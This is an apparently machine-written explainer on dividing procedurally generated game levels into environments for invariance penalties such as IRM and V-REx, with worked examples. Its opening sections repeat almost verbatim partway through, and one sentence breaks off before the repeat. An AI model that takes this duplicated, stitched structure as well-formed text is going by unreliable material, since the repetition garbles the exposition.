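# How training levels are divided into environments for invariance penalties in reinforcement learning

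## Levels, environments and invariance penalties

In reinforcement learning, an invariance penalty is an extra term in the training loss that discourages an agent from relying on features whose usefulness changes from one set of training data to another. The idea comes from supervised learning, where an image classifier can score well by labelling green landscapes as cows and then fail on a cow at the beach. Game-playing agents make the same kind of mistake when a background colour happens to accompany the right move in training. To detect such a feature, the penalty must compare at least two sets of data, which most papers on the subject call environments. Generated game levels don't come divided into environments, so someone has to decide which levels go into which.

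### Agents, games and levels

At each step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one play from start to finish), usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the policy. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

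One such process describes one level. For a whole game, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a contextual MDP, which is a family of decision processes with one member for each value of a context $c$. The context stays the same throughout an episode and can change only between episodes. Once someone fixes it, everything else follows except the set of actions, which all members share. In a procedurally generated game the context is the seed, the number from which the generator builds the level. A distribution $p(c)$ over seeds then says which levels an agent meets, and the agent's score on the game is its expected return averaged over that distribution:

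$$R(\pi,\mathcal M)=\mathbb E_{c\sim p(c)}\big[\mathcal R(\pi,\mathcal M_c)\big],$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the game, $\mathcal M_c$ is the level with seed $c$, and $\mathcal R$ is the expected return on that level. The formalism is still current. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) applies it to tasks in which the context sets physical properties such as gravity and friction and leaves the reward function alone.

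### The Procgen protocol

The standard test bed is Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 games from OpenAI that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The generator controls the layout of a level, the choice of artwork, and where and when objects appear. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has 15 actions. It never sees the seed, though it may well be able to identify the level from the image.

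Each game has two difficulty settings. In hard mode the agent trains on 500 levels, in practice for 200 million steps. In easy mode it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes roughly an eighth of the compute. In both settings, the agent is tested on levels from the full distribution, with no further training. "Easy" and "hard" describe the distribution as a whole, and individual levels within either setting vary a great deal in difficulty.

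These training sets are deliberately small. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. They chose 500 because generalisation starts to take effect near that number. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the expected return on the training levels minus that on the test levels. They warn against using it alone, since a random policy has a gap of about zero.

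Procgen's training seeds are a uniform random sample from the same distribution as the test levels, so there is no deliberate shift between the two. A correlation that the generator builds into every level therefore also holds at test time, and relying on it does not lower the agent's test score. The features that hurt the score are the ones that look useful only because 200 or 500 levels are a small sample.

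### Three ways to penalise variation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out the method usually abbreviated to IRM. They assume several datasets, one for each environment $e$, and each dataset holds independent draws of an input $X^e$ and a target $Y^e$ from that environment's own distribution. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$, a map from raw inputs to features, such that one and the same predictor $w$ on top of those features is optimal in every environment:

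$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $w\circ\Phi$ means "apply $\Phi$, then $w$", and $\bar w$ ranges over all the predictors that could replace $w$. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average target for a given feature value must be the same in every environment where that value occurs.

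A small example from the same paper illustrates the constraint. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is an effect of the target, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in both, but the best slope from $X_2$ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ therefore satisfies the constraint, while one that keeps only $X_2$ slightly violates it.

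The constraint hides one optimisation inside another, which makes it hard to train with. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1, that turns it into a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1.0. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ changes when all predictions scale slightly up or down. If rescaling would lower that loss, the predictor is not optimal in that environment and the penalty is positive. The weight $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

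It is worth putting numbers into the formula (the calculation is ours to check by hand, not one from the paper).

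## Levels, environments and invariance penalties

In reinforcement learning, an invariance penalty is an extra term in the training loss that discourages an agent from relying on features whose usefulness changes from one set of training data to another. The idea comes from supervised learning, where an image classifier can score well by labelling green landscapes as cows and then fail on a cow at the beach. Game-playing agents make the same kind of mistake when a background colour happens to accompany the right move in training. The penalty needs at least two sets of data to detect such a feature. Most papers on the subject call these sets environments, and someone has to decide which data go into each one. Levels produced by a generator are not already divided this way.

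### Agents, games and levels

At each step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one play from start to finish), usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the policy. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

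One such process describes one level. For a whole game, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a contextual MDP, which is a family of decision processes with one member for each value of a context $c$. The context stays the same throughout an episode and can change only between episodes. Once someone fixes it, everything else follows except the set of actions, which all members share. In a procedurally generated game the context is the seed, the number from which the generator builds the level. A distribution $p(c)$ over seeds then determines which levels an agent meets, and the agent's score on the game is its expected return averaged over that distribution:

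$$R(\pi,\mathcal M)=\mathbb E_{c\sim p(c)}\big[\mathcal R(\pi,\mathcal M_c)\big],$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the game, $\mathcal M_c$ is the level with seed $c$, and $\mathcal R$ is the expected return on that level. The formalism is still current: *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) applies it to tasks in which the context sets physical properties such as gravity and friction and leaves the reward function alone.

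### The Procgen protocol

Most of the work discussed below was tested on Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 games from OpenAI. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the suite, in which a generator controls each level's layout, the choice of artwork, and where and when objects appear. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and has 15 actions. It never sees the seed used to generate the level, but it may well be able to identify the level from the image.

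Each game has two difficulty modes. In hard mode, the agent trains on 500 levels, in practice for 200 million steps. In easy mode, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes roughly an eighth of the computation. In both modes, the agent is then tested on levels from the full distribution, with no further training. "Easy" and "hard" describe the distribution as a whole, and individual levels within either mode vary a great deal in difficulty.

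Agents can overfit training sets this small. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because generalisation starts to take effect near that number. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as expected return on the training levels minus expected return on the test levels. They warn against using it alone, since a random policy has a gap of about zero.

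The protocol draws training seeds uniformly at random from the same distribution as the test levels, so there is no deliberate shift between training and test. A correlation that the generator builds into every level therefore also holds at test time and doesn't lower the agent's Procgen score. The features that do lower it are the ones that look useful only because 200 or 500 training levels are a small sample.

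### Three ways to penalise variation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out the method usually abbreviated to IRM. They assume several datasets, one for each environment $e$, and each dataset holds independent draws of an input $X^e$ and a target $Y^e$ from that environment's own distribution. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$, a map from raw inputs to features, such that one and the same predictor $w$ on top of those features is optimal in every environment:

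$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $w\circ\Phi$ means "apply $\Phi$, then $w$", and $\bar w$ ranges over all predictors that could replace $w$. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average target for a given feature value must be the same in every environment where that value occurs.

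A small example from the same paper illustrates the constraint. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is an effect of the target, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in both. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ therefore satisfies the constraint, while one that keeps only $X_2$ violates it slightly.

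The constraint hides one optimisation inside another, which makes it hard to train with. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, that turns it into a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1.0. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If rescaling would reduce that loss, the predictor is not optimal in $e$ and the penalty is positive. The weight $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

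Putting the example's numbers into this formula (a derivation that goes beyond the paper) shows that the penalty depends on how the examples are divided into environments. When the two datasets are pooled in equal parts, the best slope on $X_2$ is about 0.968. At that slope, the gradient is $+0.62$ in the first environment and $-0.62$ in the second, so the two cancel in the pooled data, as they must at the best slope. IRMv1 averages within each environment and squares each gradient before adding, so the gradients don't cancel and the penalty is $0.78\lambda$. For $X_1$ with slope 1, both gradients are zero, so the penalty is also zero.

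Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare losses instead of optimal predictors. Their penalty, V-REx, is the variance of the risks:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)=\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{\mathcal R_1(\theta),\dots,\mathcal R_m(\theta)\}\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathcal R_e(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model parameters, $m$ the number of environments and $\mathcal R_e(\theta)$ the risk in environment $e$. When $\beta=0$, the formula reduces to ordinary training on all the data. As $\beta$ grows, equalizing the risks comes to dominate.

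V-REx is simple to compute, but in the same example it favours the wrong feature. Predicting $Y$ from its true cause leaves a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, a variance of 25, while setting the prediction equal to $X_2$ leaves an error of 1 in both, a variance of zero. The appendix to the 2020 preprint *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* contains a general analysis of this failure, which arises when the noise in the target differs between environments. Procgen levels differ widely in difficulty, so two environments there can also have unequal losses for reasons unrelated to any spurious feature. Krueger and colleagues advise against forcing the losses to be strictly equal, because with finite data nobody can tell a non-invariant predictor from sampling noise.

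An adversarial environment classifier uses only the agent's features. It is a second network that learns to predict from those features which environment an observation came from, while the encoder that produces them is trained to make the prediction fail. This is usually done with the gradient reversal layer from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. Matching features across environments is different from matching predictors, and it can make the features less useful. In the example above, the true cause $X_1$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a classifier can use $X_1$ to partly distinguish the environments, and training pushes the encoder to distort the one feature worth keeping.

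These penalties have a mixed record in supervised learning. On Colored MNIST, a digit-recognition task in which colour is misleading, Krueger and colleagues report 68.7% test accuracy for V-REx and 66.9% for IRM, against 17.1% for ordinary training. However, they used the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues, which they say were tuned on the test set. On the Colored MNIST task in DomainBed, an evaluation suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, V-REx scored 52.1%, IRM 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when models were selected using only the training environments.

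### What the predictor predicts

Anyone applying these penalties to reinforcement learning must first choose what to use as $Y$, because a step in a game does not come with a label as a photograph of a cow does. There are four main candidates.

- The action. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, look for a representation on which one policy is optimal in every training environment, so the policy takes the place of $w$ and expected return takes the place of (negative) risk. In imitation learning the demonstrator's action serves directly as a label, as in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023), where it goes together with an adversarial classifier.
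- The reward. Krueger and colleagues added spurious copies of state variables to simulated robot tasks, with a different scale in each environment, and trained a predictor of the next three rewards alongside the agent. V-REx beat both IRM and ordinary training on the two tasks they report, though they do not state outright which loss carried the penalty.
- The value, or the return it estimates. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, point out that the reward alone is too narrow a target. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, position and angle suffice to predict the reward, but predicting the return also takes the two velocities.
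- The temporal-difference loss. This is the squared gap between the estimated value of an action and the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, $\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-(r_t+\gamma\bar V(s_{t+1}))\big)^2$. Here $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimate for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $r_t$ is the reward, and $\bar V$ is a slowly updated estimate of value. Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, minimise it jointly with the loss of a classifier that predicts the background. One could equally well put it in the place of $\mathcal R_e$ in V-REx.

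The choice between recorded actions and value targets matters because value targets change with the agent's policy during training, while a demonstrator's recorded actions stay fixed. An unequal value loss in two environments may therefore only mean that the agent has made more progress in one of them.

### Three meanings of "environment"

The word "environment" is confusing here because it has several meanings. Cobbe and colleagues call each of their 16 games an environment. In much other work on reinforcement learning, an environment is a single level, or whatever the agent is in at the moment. In IRM, it is a probability distribution, represented by a dataset of many independent examples drawn from it.

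Sonar and colleagues met the problem head-on. They reserve "environment" for one concrete configuration and use "domain" for what IRM calls an environment, and a footnote gives the reason: the word already has another meaning in reinforcement learning. In their formulation each domain $d$ has its own dynamics, observation function and reward function, and also its own distribution $\mathcal D^d$ over environments. The score of a policy in a domain is an average over that distribution,

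$$R^d(\pi)=\mathbb E_{e\sim\mathcal D^d}\big[R_e(\pi)\big],$$

where $R_e(\pi)$ is the expected return in environment $e$. Their running example, which they also use as an experiment, is a grid in which a robot must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Red keys make one domain and green keys another. Every arrangement of obstacles, key, door and goal within the red-key domain is an environment in their sense, so a whole level is one sample from a domain.

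| Work | Family of levels | One generated instance | Data the penalty compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | environment | level | – |
| Kirk and colleagues | contextual MDP | environment instance | – |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | – | – | environment |
| Krueger and colleagues | – | – | domain |
| Sonar and colleagues | – | environment | domain |

The mix-up can also change what the penalty measures. A reader used to reinforcement learning will naturally let $e$ in the IRMv1 formula run over seeds, and $R^e$ then averages over the steps of one level instead of over many levels.

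In what follows, a game is a family of levels with shared rules and a shared goal, a level is the instance that one seed produces, and an environment is a set of data that the penalty treats as one distribution and compares with others. The rule that assigns training levels, or the steps played in them, to environments is the partition. IRM, as Zhang and colleagues put it, assumes that some partition of the training data exists. Procgen supplies a list of seeds, and there are four obvious ways to make a partition out of it:

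- Each level can be an environment of its own, which gives 200 environments in easy mode and 500 in hard mode.
- Chance can sort the levels into groups, for instance ten groups of twenty.
- Levels that share a visual theme, or some other attribute that the designer knows, can form one environment.
- An algorithm can infer the groups from the data, with no labels to start from.

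## What a partition allows a penalty to detect

An invariance penalty can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the target differs between environments. If a blue background accompanies a jump in 80% of steps in every environment, the penalty can't detect the background as spurious, even if it badly misleads the agent on new levels. The partition therefore determines which spurious features the penalty could remove.

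Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of cows. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. If the pictures are pooled, the link between cows and grass still looks strong, but nobody can see that it varies by country. They also give a real example, the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. After that, nobody could use the dataset to find out which properties of a digit hold across writers.

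### What has to hold

The argument holds only if the causal relation is stable, the spurious relation varies, and the partition matches that variation.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, use the term causal invariance for the stability of causal relations across environments. In a game with fixed rules it is plausible when the target is the correct action, since a spike that kills the agent in one level kills it in every level. It is shakier for value targets, which change with the agent's policy.

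An invariance penalty can detect a spurious relation only if the relation varies across the training levels. If the generator ties the background to the correct action equally tightly in every level, no grouping of whole levels can reveal that the relation is spurious. If the relation does vary, the partition must still put more of the levels where the spurious feature predicts the correct action well into one environment than into another, though the separation doesn't have to be perfect.

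The environments must also have support overlap, meaning that the same feature values occur in more than one environment. If one environment contains only red backgrounds and the other only blue ones, there is no background colour for which to compare the average target between them. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a fundamental limitation of invariant learning.

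These penalties don't test for causation directly. Part of IRM's purpose, according to *Against All Likelihood* (2026), is to discard every environment-specific correlation as spurious. Whether the environment-specific correlations are the spurious ones depends on who defined the environments and how.

### Two spurious features and five partitions

A small invented example makes it possible to compare partitions exactly. All the numbers in it come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

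At each step the correct action is left or right, equally often. The background, $B$, also points left or right. It agrees with the correct action in 90% of steps when a hidden factor of the level, $u$, is 0, and in 70% when $u$ is 1. The colour of the agent's sprite, $K$, also corresponds to left or right and has the same agreement rates, but they depend on a second hidden factor, $v$. These rates are the same whether the correct action is left or right. The four combinations of $u$ and $v$ are equally common, and within a level the errors in $B$ and $K$ are independent. Neither $B$ nor $K$ affects which action is correct. Over all the levels, each agrees with the correct action 80% of the time.

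| Partition | Agreement of $B$ in each environment | Agreement of $K$ in each environment | Detectable on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| By $u$ | 90%, 70% | 80%, 80% | $B$ |
| By $v$ | 80%, 80% | 90%, 70% | $K$ |
| By $u$ and $v$ | 90%, 90%, 70%, 70% | 90%, 70%, 90%, 70% | $B$ and $K$ |
| At random | 80% in all | 80% in all | neither |
| By whether $u=v$ | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | neither |

Now take a logistic predictor that uses $B$ alone. Fitted to the pooled data, it gives 80% probability to whichever action $B$ points to, which corresponds to a score of $a=\ln 4\approx 1.386$ in favour of that action. With IRMv1's dummy weight $w$ on the score, the loss on a step where $B$ is right is $\ln(1+e^{-wa})$, with derivative $-0.2a$ at $w=1$. On a step where $B$ is wrong, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{wa})$, with derivative $+0.8a$. In an environment where $B$ is right a fraction $p$ of the time, the gradient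 is therefore

$$g(p)=-0.2a\,p+0.8a\,(1-p)=a\,(0.8-p).$$

Under the partition by $u$, this comes to $-0.139$ where $p=0.9$ and $+0.139$ where $p=0.7$. The predictor is too cautious in one environment and too confident in the other. Each gradient squared is about 0.019, so IRMv1 adds $0.038\lambda$ to the loss. Under a random partition $p$ is 0.8 everywhere and the penalty is zero. (That holds for unlimited data. With a limited number of levels, chance alone makes the groups differ a little.)

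V-REx gives nearly the same result. The average loss of this predictor is 0.362 where $B$ is right 90% of the time and 0.639 where $B$ is right 70% of the time, and the variance of those two losses is also 0.019.

The partition doesn't have to match $u$ exactly. If three quarters of the levels in one environment have $u=0$ and three quarters in the other have $u=1$, the agreement rates are 85% and 75%. The gap is half what it would be with an exact match, and the penalty falls to a quarter because it squares the gradients. A label that only loosely tracks the hidden factor can still expose $B$, but the penalty needs a much larger $\lambda$ to have the same effect.

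The partition by $u$ cannot discourage the use of $K$. An agent that stops using $B$ and starts using $K$ is right just as often and incurs no penalty. Someone who measured only the agent's sensitivity to the background would conclude that the method had worked.

Splitting the levels by whether $u$ equals $v$ is almost useless, even though it uses both factors. Each environment has equal numbers of levels with $u=0$ and $u=1$, and likewise for $v$, so each feature agrees with the correct action 80% of the time in both environments. The environments differ only in the features' joint behaviour. Both features agree with the correct action in $(0.9^2+0.7^2)/2=65\%$ of steps when $u=v$, and in $0.9\times0.7=63\%$ when $u\neq v$. When $B$ and $K$ point to the same action, that action is correct 92.9% of the time in the environment with $u=v$ and 95.5% of the time in the other.

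IRM's constraint thus rules out a representation that contains $B$ and $K$ together. It still allows one that adds just $B$, or just $K$, to the causal feature, provided that the agent's mistakes about the causal feature are independent of both. Since either addition lowers the training loss, the best solution keeps a spurious feature. IRMv1 hardly penalises even the combination. For a predictor that uses both $B$ and $K$, fitted to the pooled data, the gradients are $\pm0.024$ and their squares are about 0.0006, roughly a thirtieth of the penalty for $B$ alone under the partition by $u$.

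What a partition reveals also depends on the type of penalty. $B$ points left half the time and right half the time in every environment, so an adversarial environment classifier that receives only $B$ cannot distinguish the environments, even under the partition by $u$. It would need other features that carry information about the correct action.

### Studies that vary the partition

No study appears to vary the partition while keeping the game, the agent and the penalty fixed. The direct comparisons of partitions come from supervised learning.

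The cleanest example is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), which planted misleading tokens in texts and trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, with and without the IRMv1 penalty. In the main setting, the token agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other, the same rates as for $B$ above. In the test set, the token always pointed to the wrong label. The penalty raised test accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2% on book reviews, from 41.7% to 79.8% on news articles and from 14.7% to 72.8% on film plots. It lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points on validation data where the token was still useful.

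They then varied the gap between the two agreement rates while keeping their mean at 85%. Because the mean is fixed, the pooled data should have the same distribution at every gap, and only its division into environments should change, though this is an inference from the set-up. With no gap, IRM reduced to ordinary training. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the token, and test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. The pattern also held when the shortcut came from a hidden common cause or from biased selection of examples. These results are for two environments, a planted shortcut and a single trainable layer, a much easier setting than that of an agent that learns its features from pixels.

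Partitions that come with the data have done worse. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker, He and Belinkov, in a 2021 study of natural language inference, saw limited benefits from IRM when they used a dataset's existing genres as environments. IRM did better when they constructed the environments to differ in how common a known bias was. Like a genre, a visual theme in a game is easy to label but may not track the shortcut that matters.

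A simulation in *ZIN* (2022) resembles the choice between $u$ and $v$. Two auxiliary variables describe each example. The spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time at one value of the second variable and 80% of the time at the other, regardless of the first variable. An algorithm that could divide the data using both variables removed the spurious feature and reached 78.8% average test accuracy, with 77.25% in the worst case. It also succeeded with the second variable alone, but performed poorly with only the first.

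*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) reports that IRM reached higher test accuracy on Colored MNIST with environments inferred by an algorithm than with the original handmade ones. For a predictor that relies on a spurious feature, the split that violates invariance most puts all examples where the feature agrees with the target in one environment and all those where it disagrees in the other. For $B$, this split would give agreement rates of 100% and 0%, and gradients of $-0.28$ and $+1.11$ instead of $\pm0.139$. It usually divides the steps of a single level between environments, so no grouping of whole levels can match it.

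*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two inferred partitions at the same penalty weight. Both divided the examples by how much more closely each one resembled its own class's average than the other class's. One partition measured this with the network being trained, and the other with a separate frozen network. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 78.9% with the first and 69.0% with the second. But refitting the last layer on data balanced across groups brought both variants to between 90% and 91%, so the partition had evidently affected the final classifier far more than the features underneath it. This fits a remark in *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) that environment labels help only when they reveal spurious and invariant patterns to the particular learning system.

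### Missed features

The penalty cannot detect a spurious feature whose relation to the target is the same in all the training environments. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls these "spurious invariant features", which are invariant in every observed environment but change in unseen ones. $K$ is one of them when the levels are partitioned by $u$.

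With too few environments, the penalty can also miss a combination of features that it would detect individually. Suppose the training set contains only levels in which $u$ and $v$ differ, and the partition is by $u$. $B$ is then right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, and $K$ is the other way round, so the penalty applies to each of them. But an agent can treat each feature as a vote for an action and use only the vote count. When $B$ and $K$ point to the same action, that action is right 95.5% of the time in both environments, and when they point to different actions, the count is uninformative in both. The vote count therefore satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding a third environment made of levels with $u=v=0$ would let the penalty detect this, because there the action they agree on is right 98.8% of the time.

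Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the features follow Gaussian distributions:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The environmental features $z_e$, which correspond to the spurious features, have $d_e$ dimensions, and their mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The learner observes a linear mixture of $z_c$ and $z_e$, with unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

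If $E>d_e$, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores $z_e$, except in degenerate cases. If $E\le d_e$ and the environment means are linearly independent, some representation uses $z_e$, satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor based on $z_c$ alone. That representation is therefore a better solution under IRM's objective than the predictor based on $z_c$.

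The proof comes down to counting equations. To get past the constraint, a spurious combination $p^\top z_e$ needs the same best weight in every environment. That happens when

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

with $p$ of length 1 and a single constant $\tilde\mu$, and the best weight is then $2\tilde\mu$ throughout. There is one equation for each environment and there are $d_e$ numbers in $p$ to adjust. With no more environments than spurious dimensions, and independent means, a solution exists.

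Wong and colleagues need the same condition, more environments than spurious dimensions, to guarantee that their penalty works in linear regression. But this threshold comes from the methods, and data from fewer environments can contain enough information to identify the spurious directions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) describes a simple algorithm that needs only two environments, given unlimited data and an added assumption about how the spurious features vary. The algorithm computes the covariance of the inputs within one class in each environment, and the difference between the two covariances identifies the spurious directions.

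Cutting a training set into more pieces is not enough by itself to meet the threshold. With enough data, fifty random groups of levels all have the same means, so their fifty equations reduce to one. The partition by $u$ and $v$ gives four environments that differ, for two spurious features. Nobody knows the number of spurious dimensions in real images, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that in complex data it is far larger than the number of environments.

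Their result for non-linear representations is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant one close to the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost all the training data lie in the region where it matches the invariant predictor, so the penalty is close to zero. But the predictor relies on the spurious features once the test environment is far enough from all the training ones. To rule this out, the training environments would have to cover the range of possible environments, in which case ordinary training should do about as well. This particular failure is less of a worry on Procgen, which has no deliberate shift between training and test, than in a game tested on themes the agent has never seen.

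The IRMv1 penalty also approaches zero when a network fits its training data very closely, whichever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, show that if the training losses add up to at most $\delta$, the squared IRMv1 gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. An agent that has memorised its 200 levels could therefore satisfy IRMv1 even under a perfect partition.

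Yoshida and Slavakis also measured what happens when environments become more alike. They simulated five causal and five spurious variables in two environments, each defined by a noise level, and compared IRMv1's learned weights with the correct ones. With the first noise level fixed at 0.2, they lowered the second from 2 to 1 and then 0.6. The error in the weights on the causal variables rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then 1.42, and the error on the spurious variables rose from 0.21 to 0.46 and then 0.69. These results support the same conclusion as the experiment with a fixed mean, but they are weaker evidence on partitions because the 0.49 had a standard deviation of 0.84 across runs, and changing the noise changes the pooled data as well as the contrast between environments.

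### False alarms

The opposite error is to penalise a good predictor. V-REx did this in the earlier example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, and it also does this when environments differ in difficulty.

Suppose that half of the levels in the game with features $B$ and $K$ are open and half are cluttered, independently of $u$ and $v$. An agent that relies only on the layout finds the correct action in 95% of steps in open levels and 75% in cluttered ones, and its confidence matches those rates. If the partition separates open levels from cluttered ones, the agent's average losses in the two environments are 0.199 and 0.562, with a variance of 0.033. An agent that uses only the background, $B$, is right 80% of the time in both environments, with a loss of 0.500 in each, so its variance is zero. The layout agent is more accurate overall, but the background agent has the lower V-REx objective once the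 weight $\beta$ exceeds about 7. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for both agents, because rescaling their scores would not reduce the loss of either one in either environment.

Wong and colleagues showed the same failure on a version of Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others. They calculated the V-REx penalty for a predictor that uses only the digit and for one that uses only the misleading colour. When the environments contained the same mix of digits, the penalty was zero for the digit predictor and 0.0054 for the colour predictor, as it should be. When the mix differed, so that one environment was harder than the other, the digit predictor had the higher penalty, at 0.0011 compared with 0.0004 for the colour predictor.

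With different mixes of digits, the test accuracy of trained networks also fell, from 67.4% to 58.2% for V-REx and from 67.2% to 61.3% for IRM. Unequal difficulty therefore affects the IRMv1 penalty in practice. Wong and colleagues attribute this weakness to the penalty averaging the gradient over a whole environment, so it needs a lot of data to detect a violation confined to a few examples.

Their remedy is to weight each example by how common its causal features are in the other environment before comparing the two environments' losses. In the game, a cluttered level would then count for little in the comparison with an environment where clutter is rare. This version reached 75.1% with equal mixes and 74.7% with unequal ones. The weights depend on the causal features, which the method also has to estimate, so it alternates between the two and has no guarantee of converging. All the methods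 in this comparison also used validation data from the test environment to select models. On five standard image datasets, the remedy averaged 62.5%, against 62.0% for ordinary training.

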